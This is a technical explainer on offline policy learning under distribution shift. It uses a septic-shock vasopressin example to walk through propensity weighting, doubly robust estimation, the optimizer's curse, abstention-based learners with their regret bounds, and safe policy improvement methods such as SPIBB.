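# Abstention and pessimism in offline policy learning under distribution shift

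## Learning decisions from old data

Offline policy learning means choosing a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of past decisions, recorded when people or an earlier computer system made them. The learner cannot experiment. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists all work on the problem, and typical applications are medicine, advertising, and news or product recommendation. When decisions come in sequence and each changes the situation for the next, the problem is called offline reinforcement learning.

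The reason to accept such a restriction is easiest to see in medicine. A program that learns by trial and error has to try some bad treatments, and Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, argue that nobody could justify that risk to patients outside a formal trial. Simulated patients can rarely replace real ones either. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that human biology and psychology are hard to model accurately. Hospitals do, however, have years of records that a program can learn from instead.

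### One patient, one outcome

In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it, then decide whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for that decision from the records of 3,608 patients in California. Their study, known as OVISS, models the decision as one that doctors make every hour, but a single decision per patient is enough to explain the basic ideas.

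Let x stand for the covariates, which are everything recorded about a patient before the decision, such as age, blood tests and organ function. Action 1 adds vasopressin and action 0 does not. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, but the record holds only one of them, and collecting more records does not reveal the other. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan et al., 2015) gives an example of the same problem in advertising, where a website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on the ones it didn't show.

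The standard vocabulary, which Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, set out in much this form, goes as follows.

- A *policy* π maps covariates to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The doctors' own habits are the *logging policy*, and the records they left behind are the *logged data*.
- The *value* of a policy is V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], here the survival rate if π made every decision.
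- *Regret* is V(π*) − V(π), where π* is the best policy in a stated class, for instance all decision trees with three levels. Zero regret means best in that class, which may still be a poor class.
- The *treatment effect* τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] is the average gain from vasopressin among patients of kind x. With no restriction on the class, the best policy treats wherever τ(x) is positive.
- The *propensity* e(x) is the probability that the doctors gave vasopressin to a patient of kind x.
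- *Overlap* holds if, for some κ above zero, every action had at least probability κ in every kind of case, so that e(x) lies between κ and 1 − κ.

All of this also assumes that, among patients with the same x, the doctors' choice is unrelated to how the patient would have fared. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness, and no one can confirm it from the data. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that the OVISS records left out antibiotics, culture results and control of the infection's source, all of which affect both treatment and survival. A hidden factor would not have to be very large to explain away the whole result. By the study's own calculation, one that raised both mortality and agreement with the rule by a little over 45% could do so.

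### Weighting the records

The following figures are invented. Two hundred patients arrive, half of them severely ill, and the doctors mostly keep vasopressin for the severe cases.

| Patients | Action taken | Number | Survivors | Probability of that action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Vasopressin | 80 | 48 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Severe | None | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Mild | Vasopressin | 20 | 18 | 0.2 | 5 |
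| Mild | None | 80 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Treated patients survived more often than untreated patients in both groups, by 60% to 40% among the severe cases and by 90% to 80% among the mild ones. The drug still looks harmful in the raw comparison, where 66 of the 100 treated patients survived against 72 of the 100 untreated, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with.

Inverse propensity weighting removes the distortion. It keeps only the records in which the doctors happened to do what the candidate policy would have done, and divides each outcome by the probability of that action:

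V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} · Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

For the policy "treat everyone", this gives (48 × 1.25 + 18 × 5) / 200 = 0.75. For "treat no one", it gives (8 × 5 + 64 × 1.25) / 200 = 0.60, and for "treat only the severe", it gives 0.70. If the class contains only these three policies, treating only the severe has a regret of 0.05.

Inverse propensity weighting works because the propensity cancels. Among patients of kind x, a share P(a | x) received action a, and under unconfoundedness their average outcome is E[Y(a) | x]. Their contribution to the sum is therefore P(a | x) · E[Y(a) | x] / P(a | x), which equals E[Y(a) | x]. Overlap keeps the denominator away from zero.

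This weighting increases the variance of the estimate. Each of the 20 mild patients on vasopressin counts as five patients, so one more death among them would lower the estimate for "treat everyone" by 0.025, four times the effect of one more death among the severe patients on the drug. With a propensity of 0.01, a single record would count 100 times.

An analyst could instead fit a model ĝ(a, x) that predicts the outcome of each action, and average its predictions. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. It avoids large weights but inherits every error in the model. The doubly robust score combines the two:

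φ(a) = ĝ(a, x) + (1{A = a} / P̂(a | x)) · (Y − ĝ(a, x))

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and, where a record of action a exists, adds the prediction error weighted by the inverse of the propensity. The estimate is right if either the model or the propensity is right. Suppose the model puts the survival of mild patients on vasopressin at 70% when the truth is 90%. It predicts 70 survivors among 100 patients. For the 20 who actually received the drug, it predicts 14 survivors, but 18 survived. The propensity is 0.2, so the error of 4 gets a weight of 5, which adds 20 and corrects the total to 90. Now suppose the model is right but the analyst takes the propensity to be 0.5. The prediction errors sum to zero, so the wrong weight doesn't change the total.

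In practice both models are somewhat wrong, and the combined effect of their errors is roughly the product of the two. Sawarni and colleagues show that this effect is negligible if each model's error shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −1/4, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, and leaving constants aside, two models that are each off by 0.1 have about the same effect as a single error of 0.01. The guarantee requires the analyst to fit both models on different records from the ones the models score. The correction does not address hidden confounding, since both models use only x.

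### Decisions in sequence

Doctors decide about vasopressin repeatedly during a patient's stay. OVISS divided each stay into up to 120 hourly steps. In each step, the patient is in a *state* (14 changing measurements, plus fixed facts such as age), the doctor takes an *action*, a numerical *reward* follows, and the patient moves to a new state through a random *transition*. The number of steps is the *horizon* H. A policy now maps states to actions, and its value is the expected sum of rewards, with later ones discounted. At the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward 120 hours away counts for about 30% of an immediate one.

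Weighting extends in principle to H steps by multiplying the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities across all the steps, but the product can become very large. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single state and two actions, where the logging policy chooses by coin flip at each step. A policy that always picks the same action matches all twenty actions in a twenty-step record only about once in a million records. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon. If the ratio at each step can reach C, the error of the estimate grows with the square root of C to the power H.

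If the current state holds everything relevant to the future (the Markov assumption), we do not need to find whole histories that match. We can instead learn the immediate reward and the likely next state for each state and action, and chain these together. In the coin-flip problem, a few hundred steps would be enough. The assumption is more doubtful for a patient in shock. Murray and colleagues point out that 14 current measurements omit trends and earlier treatment, so two patients who need different care can look identical.

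The logged data must provide *coverage*, meaning that they contain the states and actions a policy would produce. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage by the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, between how often the best policy would visit the pair and how often it occurs in the data. A ratio of 1 means the pairs occur in the data in the same proportions as under the best policy. If there is only one state and the best action makes up 5% of the data, the ratio is 20. This measure concerns coverage of the best policy alone, which is a far weaker requirement than coverage of every policy one might consider.

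OVISS estimated that its rule would earn 31 points more reward on the study's scale than the clinicians had (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients set aside from the original California data, though, the interval ran from −48 to 129. Patients whose care agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81), a difference that Murray and colleagues consider larger than the trial evidence on such drugs would suggest. No one had tested the rule prospectively when OVISS appeared. Only three of the 50 health-care studies of this type from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested their policies in a prospective human trial.

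### Three kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" can mean that the policy's choices, the cases, or the outcomes differ from those in the logged data, and each kind of shift has different remedies.

A learned policy may make choices that the logging policy rarely made. The OVISS rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients in the external data, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule and the clinicians both started the drug, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended. Only the decisions differ here, since the patients and the drug are the same. How much can be concluded from the records depends on overlap and coverage. If the doctors in the invented table had never treated a mild case, its third row would be empty and estimating the value of "treat everyone" would require a guess. The problem compounds in sequences of decisions, because an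 unusual action can lead to a state that never appears in the data, where the next choice is even less reliable.

The mix of cases may change. If the policy "treat everyone" from the table is used in a hospital where 80% of patients are severe, its value falls from 0.75 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, though the drug works as before. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, observe that the new hospital's covariates are usually available, so an analyst can measure this change and reweight for it. Preparing for the worst case is then often unnecessary. Reweighting fails, however, for kinds of patient who never appear in the old records.

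The outcomes of the same action may also change while the cases look the same. Wang and colleagues give the example of advertising, where customers' behaviour changes although the population stays much the same. In the hospital, a resistant infection might cut the survival of mild patients on vasopressin from 90% to 70%. Doctors couldn't detect this shift from the old records or the new patients' charts on arrival, only from new outcomes. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the size of the shift and protect against the worst change within it.

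### The optimiser's curse

Even with no shift in cases or outcomes, the policy with the highest estimated value tends to be worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three treatments are equally good, and a study estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of the three exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the figures for other numbers of options, which rise from 0.56 with two to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

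The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's estimation error. Since that error averages zero, the overestimate averages at least zero.

Real differences between options shrink the effect, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published.

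Uneven data make this overestimation worse. If two equally good actions have 100 records each and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate is too high by about 0.06 on average. If one action has only 4 records, the average error rises to 0.20. In a more extreme example from Chen and colleagues, action 1 has a true mean of 1 and all but one of the records, while action 2 has a true mean of 0 and a single record. The greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest unadjusted estimate, chooses action 2 whenever that one record is high enough. They prove that this happens at least 7.5% of the time. With very many records of action 1, it happens about 16% of the time. Adding more data on action 1 does not eliminate the error, even though the data cover the best policy almost perfectly.

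Policy learning compares every rule in a class, which is often enormous. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) stress in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased, the estimate for the winning policy is biased upward. Doubly robust scores do not prevent this. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that they overstate a policy's value when the same records are used to choose and evaluate it, because the optimiser selects cases whose scores are inflated by noise. The usual remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on another, which gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's value but does not correct a bad choice.

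Four responses concern how to choose an action or policy. Abstention lets a policy decline a case in return for a small reward. Pessimism ranks actions or policies by a lower confidence bound, the estimate minus an allowance for its uncertainty, so that one lucky record is not enough to put an option first. Randomisation spreads the decision over several actions, so that an adversary who picks the most damaging shift cannot target a single action. The greedy rule acts on the best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty, which is right when the allowance would do more harm than the errors it prevents.

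## Rewarding a policy for abstaining

A policy class normally contains only rules that either treat or do not treat each patient, so the learned policy assigns an action even to patients for whom the records show hardly any difference between the two. If a policy may instead abstain and leave such cases to someone else, the learner needs to assign a reward to abstaining. Without a penalty for abstaining, a policy could avoid every mistake by abstaining on every case. But abstaining could never beat the better of the two actions if it earned only the expected reward of choosing between them by coin flip.

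### Chow's rule

The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to misreadings, rejected characters and correct readings. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for rejecting and the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and let η(x) be the probability that the right label for an input x is 1. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection incurs a loss of 1/2 − p, where p lies between 0 and 1/2. Choosing the likelier label has an expected loss of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Rejecting is better when this exceeds 1/2 − p, which happens when η(x) is within p of 1/2. With p = 0.1, the machine rejects any character whose likelier label has a probability below 60%.

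The same reasoning links the error rate to the rejection rate. Suppose an operator lowers the tolerated chance of error per character from 20% to 19%. Each newly rejected character had about a 20% chance of being wrong, so every 100 extra rejections remove about 20 errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone, so nobody has to check which readings were wrong.

All of this requires the correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A learner that starts from data can only estimate these probabilities, but it can decide where to abstain without estimating them, and this also speeds up learning.

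### Near-ties and the speed of learning

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, studied how quickly a learner approaches the best classifier in a given class. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors in the data. Its success depends on the flexibility of the class, measured by the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of cases that members of the class can label in every possible way. With n records, the chosen classifier's error rate exceeds the best one's by at most order √(d/n). Halving that bound takes four times as many records, but would take only twice as many if the rate were d/n.

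Near-ties between classifiers cause the slow rate. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 200 of 1,000 records, and one is right on 104 of them and the other on 96. Even if the two were equally good, the lead would have a standard deviation of about 14, so a lead of 8 is weak evidence that the first is better. The learner still has to pick one. Earlier work obtained fast rates by assuming that the best possible classifier belongs to the class and that no label is close to a coin flip. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy cite results showing that, for some classes, no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than 1/√n when the best possible classifier lies outside the class, even if the labels contain no noise.

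Abstention makes both assumptions unnecessary. When two classifiers disagree on a case with two possible labels, one is right and the other is wrong, so on the disputed cases their error rates average exactly 1/2. Abstaining there costs 1/2 − p. A combined classifier that abstains wherever the two disagree therefore beats their average by p times the share of disputed cases. If they disagree often, this advantage is large, and if they disagree rarely, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy turn this into an algorithm whose excess cost is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

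(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (np).

A very small p is enough. At p = 0.01, abstaining has a loss of 0.49, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. If a coin flip decides every case where the policy abstains, the method still has the usual rate of √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

### A bonus instead of a discount

In classification, every record contains the right label, so an analyst can score any classifier on it. Treatment records lack the outcome of the other action, so Sawarni and colleagues weight them, and they replace the discount on errors with a bonus on outcomes. An abstaining policy maps covariates to 1, 0 or *, where * stands for abstention. The reward for * is

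(Y(1) + Y(0)) / 2 + p,

which is the average outcome of a fair coin flip between the two actions plus the abstention bonus p. The value of a policy under this scoring is V⁽ᵖ⁾(π). For a policy that never abstains, it is simply V(π).

Let m(x) be the average of the two expected outcomes for patients of kind x. The better action gives m(x) + |τ(x)|/2 and abstaining gives m(x) + p, so abstaining beats both actions exactly when |τ(x)| < 2p. Chow's rule is the special case in which the actions are labels and the outcome is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. Then τ(x) = 2η(x) − 1, so abstaining beats both labels when η(x) is within p of 1/2.

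In the invented hospital data above, the effect of vasopressin is 0.2 among severe patients and 0.1 among mild ones. With p = 0.08, the threshold is 0.16, so the ideal policy treats the severe patients and abstains on the mild ones. For a mild patient, abstaining scores 0.85 + 0.08 = 0.93 and treating scores 0.90. Overall, this policy scores 0.765, compared with 0.75 for treating everyone.

The threshold applies to the size of the effect, not to how well it is known. If a million records established that the drug raises survival among mild patients by one percentage point, the ideal policy would still abstain on those patients. It would treat a rare kind of patient who benefits greatly, even if only three such patients appear in the records. Uncertainty matters only because τ(x) is unknown, so the learner has to estimate from limited data where abstaining is worthwhile.

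### The two-stage learner

Sawarni and colleagues propose a learner that looks for policies it cannot tell apart using the data and abstains where those policies choose different actions. When the propensities are known, it works as follows.

1. Divide the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, estimate the value of every policy in the class by inverse propensity weighting, and take the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Economists call this empirical welfare maximisation.
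3. Keep every policy whose estimated value is close to that of π̂.
4. For each policy kept, construct a version that acts where the policy agrees with π̂ and abstains where it does not.
5. On the second half, estimate the value of each version, including the bonus, and choose the highest.

How close is close enough in step 3 depends on how much a policy disagrees with π̂. Write L for the complexity term d log(n/d) + log(1/δ), and α for √(L/n). The allowance is

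(c/κ) · (α² + α√Δ),

where c is a constant that the theory leaves open and Δ is the average difference between the two policies' weighted outcomes in the records, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two policies that agree on 99% of patients share nearly all of their estimation error, so even a small gap between their estimates is informative. Policies that disagree on half of the patients need a larger allowance.

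Suppose the class consists of rules that give vasopressin to patients whose severity score, from 0 to 10, reaches some cutoff. On the first half of the records, a cutoff of 6 has the highest estimated survival, at 74.0%. A cutoff of 4 stays in the set with 73.6%, while a cutoff of 9 drops out with 68%. The rules with cutoffs 4 and 6 disagree about patients who score at least 4 but below 6, who make up 15% of all patients. The abstaining version of the cutoff-4 rule treats patients who score 6 or more, doesn't treat those below 4, and abstains on the rest.

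On the second half, the two cutoffs score 73.4% and 73.8%. The abstaining version scores their average, 73.6%, plus a bonus of p = 0.05 for the 15% of patients on whom it abstains. The bonus adds 0.75 percentage points, for a total of 74.35%, which is higher than either cutoff's score. The set also contains π̂ itself, whose version never abstains, so the learner abstains only if doing so scores better on the fresh records. The final policy abstains only where π̂ disagrees with one particular alternative, so it may still act where other near-optimal policies disagree with π̂.

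The learner never estimates the effect τ(x). Sawarni and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the effect can be a complicated function of the covariates even when the permitted policies are simple. Learning a single cutoff takes far less data than estimating the drug's effect for every combination of age, blood tests and organ function.

### Why the regret falls with 1/n

Sawarni and colleagues define the abstaining regret as V(π*) − V⁽ᵖ⁾(π̃), where π̃ is the learner's final policy and π* is the best policy in the original class, which never abstains. Their proof depends on the width w of the near-optimal set, the largest share of patients on whom any two policies in the set disagree. The steps below omit constants and a smaller term in α².

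With high probability, the set contains π*, and every member's value is within (α/κ)√w of π*'s value. A wider set therefore allows a larger estimation error, but it also contains a policy that disagrees with π̂ on at least w/2 of the patients. This is because the two members that disagree most with each other do so on a share w of the patients. Wherever they disagree, one of them must also disagree with π̂, so at least one of the two disagrees with π̂ on w/2 or more of the patients.

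The abstaining version of this policy has the average value of the policy and π̂, plus a bonus of p for each disputed patient. Its value is therefore at least V(π*) − (α/κ)√w + pw/2. The choice on the second half adds another error of order (α/κ)√w. Together, this gives

regret ≤ (α/κ)√w − (p/2)w.

The estimation error grows with the square root of the width, while the bonus grows with the width itself. Taking α/κ = 0.01 and p = 0.05 as an example:

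| Width of the set | Estimation error | Bonus | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00100 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4% | 0.00200 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 16% | 0.00400 | 0.00400 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.00500 | 0.00625 | −0.00125 |

The least favourable width is (α/(κp))², which is 4% here. At that width the bound equals α²/(2pκ²). Since α² is L/n, the regret is at most of order

L / (pnκ²),

however wide the set turns out to be. This is the main theorem. Sawarni and colleagues describe the bonus as a synthetic margin, since it does the work of the usual assumption that treatment effects stay away from zero.

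Without a bonus, only the estimation error remains. The width can be as large as 1, so the bound becomes (1/κ)√(L/n), and the rate returns to 1/√n. Sawarni and colleagues prove this for the policy learned with any p, provided that a fair coin decides the abstained cases. No method can improve on 1/√n in general without further assumptions, and empirical welfare maximisation has the same rate. Their conclusion that their method carries no added risk is true of the rate, but the constants may differ, and on a given set of records, flipping a coin between π̂ and the alternative can do worse than following π̂.

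### Estimated propensities

An analyst knows the propensities in a randomised trial but has to estimate them from hospital records. Simply inserting the estimates into the weights spoils the fast rate unless their error shrinks as fast as 1/√n, which is the rate for a correctly specified parametric model. Sawarni and colleagues therefore give a doubly robust version of the learner. It uses doubly robust scores in place of weighted outcomes throughout, and increases α by Err, an upper bound on the combined error of the propensity model and the outcome model. The regret is then at most of order

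L / (pnκ²) + Err² / (pκ²).

Under the n^(−1/4) condition given earlier, the second term shrinks as fast as the first, but it can still be large at a particular sample size. Suppose the estimated propensity and the predicted outcomes of both actions are all off by 0.1. Then Err² is 0.1² × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.0002. With p = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the second term is 0.4, which is too large to give a useful guarantee about survival rates. With κ = 0.3, it is about 0.04.

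The analyst also has to supply Err in advance, although nobody can directly observe the errors it concerns. Sawarni and colleagues suggest raising the constant in step 3 instead. This preserves the rate under the same condition on the two models, but the analyst still has to choose the constant.

### Where the bonus comes from

The abstaining regret includes the bonus in the learner's value but not in the comparator's. In the invented hospital, the ideal abstaining policy scores 0.765, so its regret compared with treating everyone is −0.015. But if a coin flip decides the mild patients' treatment, actual survival is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.725, 2.5 percentage points lower than if everyone were treated.

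Sawarni and colleagues point out that research on abstention commonly uses this comparison. It answers the practical question of whether a policy that can refer cases does at least as well as the best policy that cannot. Finding the best abstaining policy is harder. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy mention earlier work by Herbei and Wegkamp that let the comparator abstain too and needed a special assumption about noise to reach fast rates.

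The best argument for the framework is that whoever takes over the abstained cases may actually earn the bonus. If they beat a coin flip by at least p on average, the fast bound applies to actual outcomes. This can be hard even when p is only 0.05 or 0.01, because the ideal policy abstains on the patients for whom beating a coin flip by p is hardest. When |τ(x)| is below 2p, even the better action beats a coin flip by less than p, so a doctor who knows only x cannot earn the bonus.

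A doctor who knows more than x might do better, for instance by using the culture results missing from the OVISS records. The value of abstaining therefore depends on who receives the case and what they know, which a fixed bonus for every patient reflects only crudely. Sawarni and colleagues also use the learner to hand abstained cases to an existing policy, and show that one can interpret the bonus as protection against a shift in outcomes.

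### When every effect has a known minimum size

Suppose the effect is at least h in size for every kind of patient, and the analyst knows h. The better action then beats a coin flip by at least h/2, so choosing it based on x alone gains at least as much as an abstention bonus of h/2. Sawarni and colleagues run their learner with p = h/2 on two thirds of the records and use the remaining third to choose actions for the cases on which it abstains. The final policy always acts, and the theorem bounds its ordinary regret, with no bonus for either the learned policy or the policy it is compared with.

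How to settle the abstained cases depends on the policy class. The *combinatorial diameter* D of a class is the largest number of distinct covariate profiles on which two of its policies can disagree. If D is finite, the learner can use the last third of the records to choose an action for each remaining profile, and the regret is of order (D + L)/(κ²hn). Ten yes-or-no covariates produce 1,024 profiles, so D is at most 1,024. D is infinite for cutoff rules on a continuous measurement such as blood pressure. For classification, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove that a rate of 1/n across all distributions of cases requires both a finite D and a positive h.

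If D is infinite, the learner can estimate τ(x) for the abstained cases and follow its sign. Suppose the error of that estimate shrinks as n^(−1/4). Following the estimated sign for every patient would then give regret of order n^(−1/2). Ignoring powers of h, the two-stage method multiplies this rate by the square root of the gap in value between the best possible policy and the best policy in the class, and adds terms that shrink faster, as n^(−3/4) or n^(−1). If the gap is 0.01, the main term falls to a tenth. A class that comes close to containing the best policy is therefore useful, whereas earlier results of this kind required the class to contain it.

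The minimum effect condition is demanding because it rules out patients for whom the two treatments are about equally good. Such patients must exist if a drug helps some patients and harms others, and its effect changes gradually between them. The analyst also needs a trustworthy value for h, because a value that is too high would invalidate the guarantee.

### How many records the fast rate needs

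A rate of 1/n eventually beats 1/√n, but the factors in front determine when. With the unstated constants set to one, the fast bound L/(pnκ²) is smaller than the slow bound (1/κ)√(L/n) only if

n > L / (pκ)².

L = 50 is roughly the value for a class of VC dimension 4, such as linear rules on three covariates, when samples are large. With p = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the fast bound becomes the smaller one at 2,000,000 cases. With κ = 0.5, meaning a fair coin assigned the treatments, this happens at 80,000. Lowering p to 0.01 multiplies both numbers by 25.

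At the crossing point, both bounds equal p. The fast rate therefore improves the guarantee only when the slow bound already guarantees regret below p, the bonus for a single abstention. For a study the size of OVISS (3,608 patients), with L = 50, p = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the fast bound is about 28 and the slow one about 1.2. Neither is informative, because regret in survival cannot exceed 1. Even with κ = 0.5, the fast bound is about 1.1, while the slow one is 0.24.

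These figures are rough because the true constants could raise or lower them. Worst-case bounds also tend to be far too pessimistic for typical problems. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether abstention helps with a few thousand records.

### Simulations and practical limits

Sawarni and colleagues compared their learner with empirical welfare maximisation on artificial data with known ground truth. They drew covariates from a normal distribution and assigned treatment with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Outcomes lay between 0 and 1 and followed linear, nonlinear or more complex patterns. They also varied the noise level, sample size and number of covariates. The policy class consisted of simple threshold rules, and the bonus was 0.05. In every configuration, the abstaining policy had a higher average value than the policy from empirical welfare maximisation and outperformed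 it in most repetitions.

This supports the method by its own measure, V⁽ᵖ⁾, which gives the abstaining policy 0.05 for each case it declines. The competing policy cannot receive this reward. Declining any case with an effect below 0.1 therefore raises the score automatically. The experiment shows that the learner finds enough such cases to score higher than its competitor, in samples where the theory alone may guarantee little. It does not show that patients would do better, which would require comparing actual outcomes under a specified fallback.

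The framework covers only two actions, whereas doctors often choose among several drugs or doses. The proof relies on this restriction. With two actions, policies that disagree about a patient recommend both options between them, so the average of their values equals the value of choosing at random. If there were three drugs, two policies would recommend at most two of them, and their average value would no longer be that of a random choice among all three.

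Computation is another obstacle, since Sawarni and colleagues leave open how to run the learner efficiently for popular classes such as decision trees. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no splits has up to seven splits and eight leaves. With ten yes-or-no covariates and two possible actions at each leaf, there are 10⁷ × 2⁸, or about 2.6 billion, ways to fill in the tree, many of them equivalent. Checking each one to find the near-optimal set quickly becomes impractical as covariates are added. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy note that even finding the single classifier with the fewest errors can be computationally hard, and suggest replacing the error count with a smoother loss in some cases.

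### Abstention rewards for language models

Developers must also decide how much to reward abstention when they train language models to admit that they don't know an answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 5.3 to 37.2 percentage points. With a reward that treated abstentions as errors, the model answered more questions correctly (60.3% against 56.6%) but got 39.5% wrong. Raising the abstention reward to 0.5 moves the break-even chance to 75%, and abstentions rose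 from 24.0% to 33.7%. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0, but their main measure also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. Unlike policy learning from old records, such training is mostly online. The model keeps producing new answers, and a grader with access to the right answers can score each of them. When Wei and colleagues instead trained the same model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, it still got 43.7% of the questions wrong.

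## Leaving uncertain cases to an existing policy

When a policy abstains, something else has to choose the treatment. The natural candidate is the *baseline policy*, an existing, trusted policy such as the doctors' current practice. If the baseline also produced the logged data, its value is easy to estimate. In the invented hospital above, 138 of the 200 patients survived, so the doctors' practice has an estimated value of 0.69, with no need for weights or an outcome model. This suggests aiming for a policy that very probably beats the baseline, which is a more modest goal than finding the best rule in a class. Researchers call this safe policy improvement.

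### Testing the whole policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user set a minimum acceptable value and a tolerated probability δ of adopting a policy that falls below it. In the experiments, the minimum was the baseline's estimated value. The algorithm uses one fifth of the records to choose a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. If the bound reaches the minimum, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays.

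The method tests only one candidate because each test could accept a bad policy. If two bad policies each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. The search therefore looks for a policy that seems likely both to pass and to perform well. With few records, the search tends to overfit, choosing a candidate that looks excellent in the training data but fails the test. To limit overfitting, Thomas and colleagues can restrict the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%.

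The method was tested on mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With a bound that makes no simplifying assumptions, 900 recorded attempts were enough to find an improvement, or 400 with the restricted search. Approximate bounds needed fewer, in some cases only 50. Such bounds can exceed the tolerated error rate, which was 5%, but bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car and never in a grid-navigation problem or a marketing problem based on company data.

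These error rates come from a version that repeats the procedure, gathering new data with the policies it has accepted. The 5% limit applies to each round. The original article put the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the chance over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50%.

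Testing a learned policy as a whole often leaves the existing policy unchanged. In the Californian patients set aside in OVISS, the interval for the learned rule's advantage over clinicians included zero, so a test on those patients would have kept the clinicians' practice. The outcome would be the same whether the rule was poor for everyone or good for most patients and unproven for the rest.

### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

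*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method for choosing separately for each state-action pair whether to depart from the baseline policy. It counts how often each pair occurs in the logged data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability in each state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.

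The table shows one state with four actions and a threshold of 10. The record counts are invented, and the rest follows an example from Laroche and colleagues.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Greedy rule | SPIBB | SPIBB variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

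The greedy rule always takes action 4, based on eight records. SPIBB keeps the probability of action 4 at 20% and moves action 2's probability to action 3, which raises the estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. This is easy to carry out if the baseline is a doctor. The doctor chooses first, and the system accepts actions 1 and 4, which are rare in the records, but replaces action 2 with action 3.

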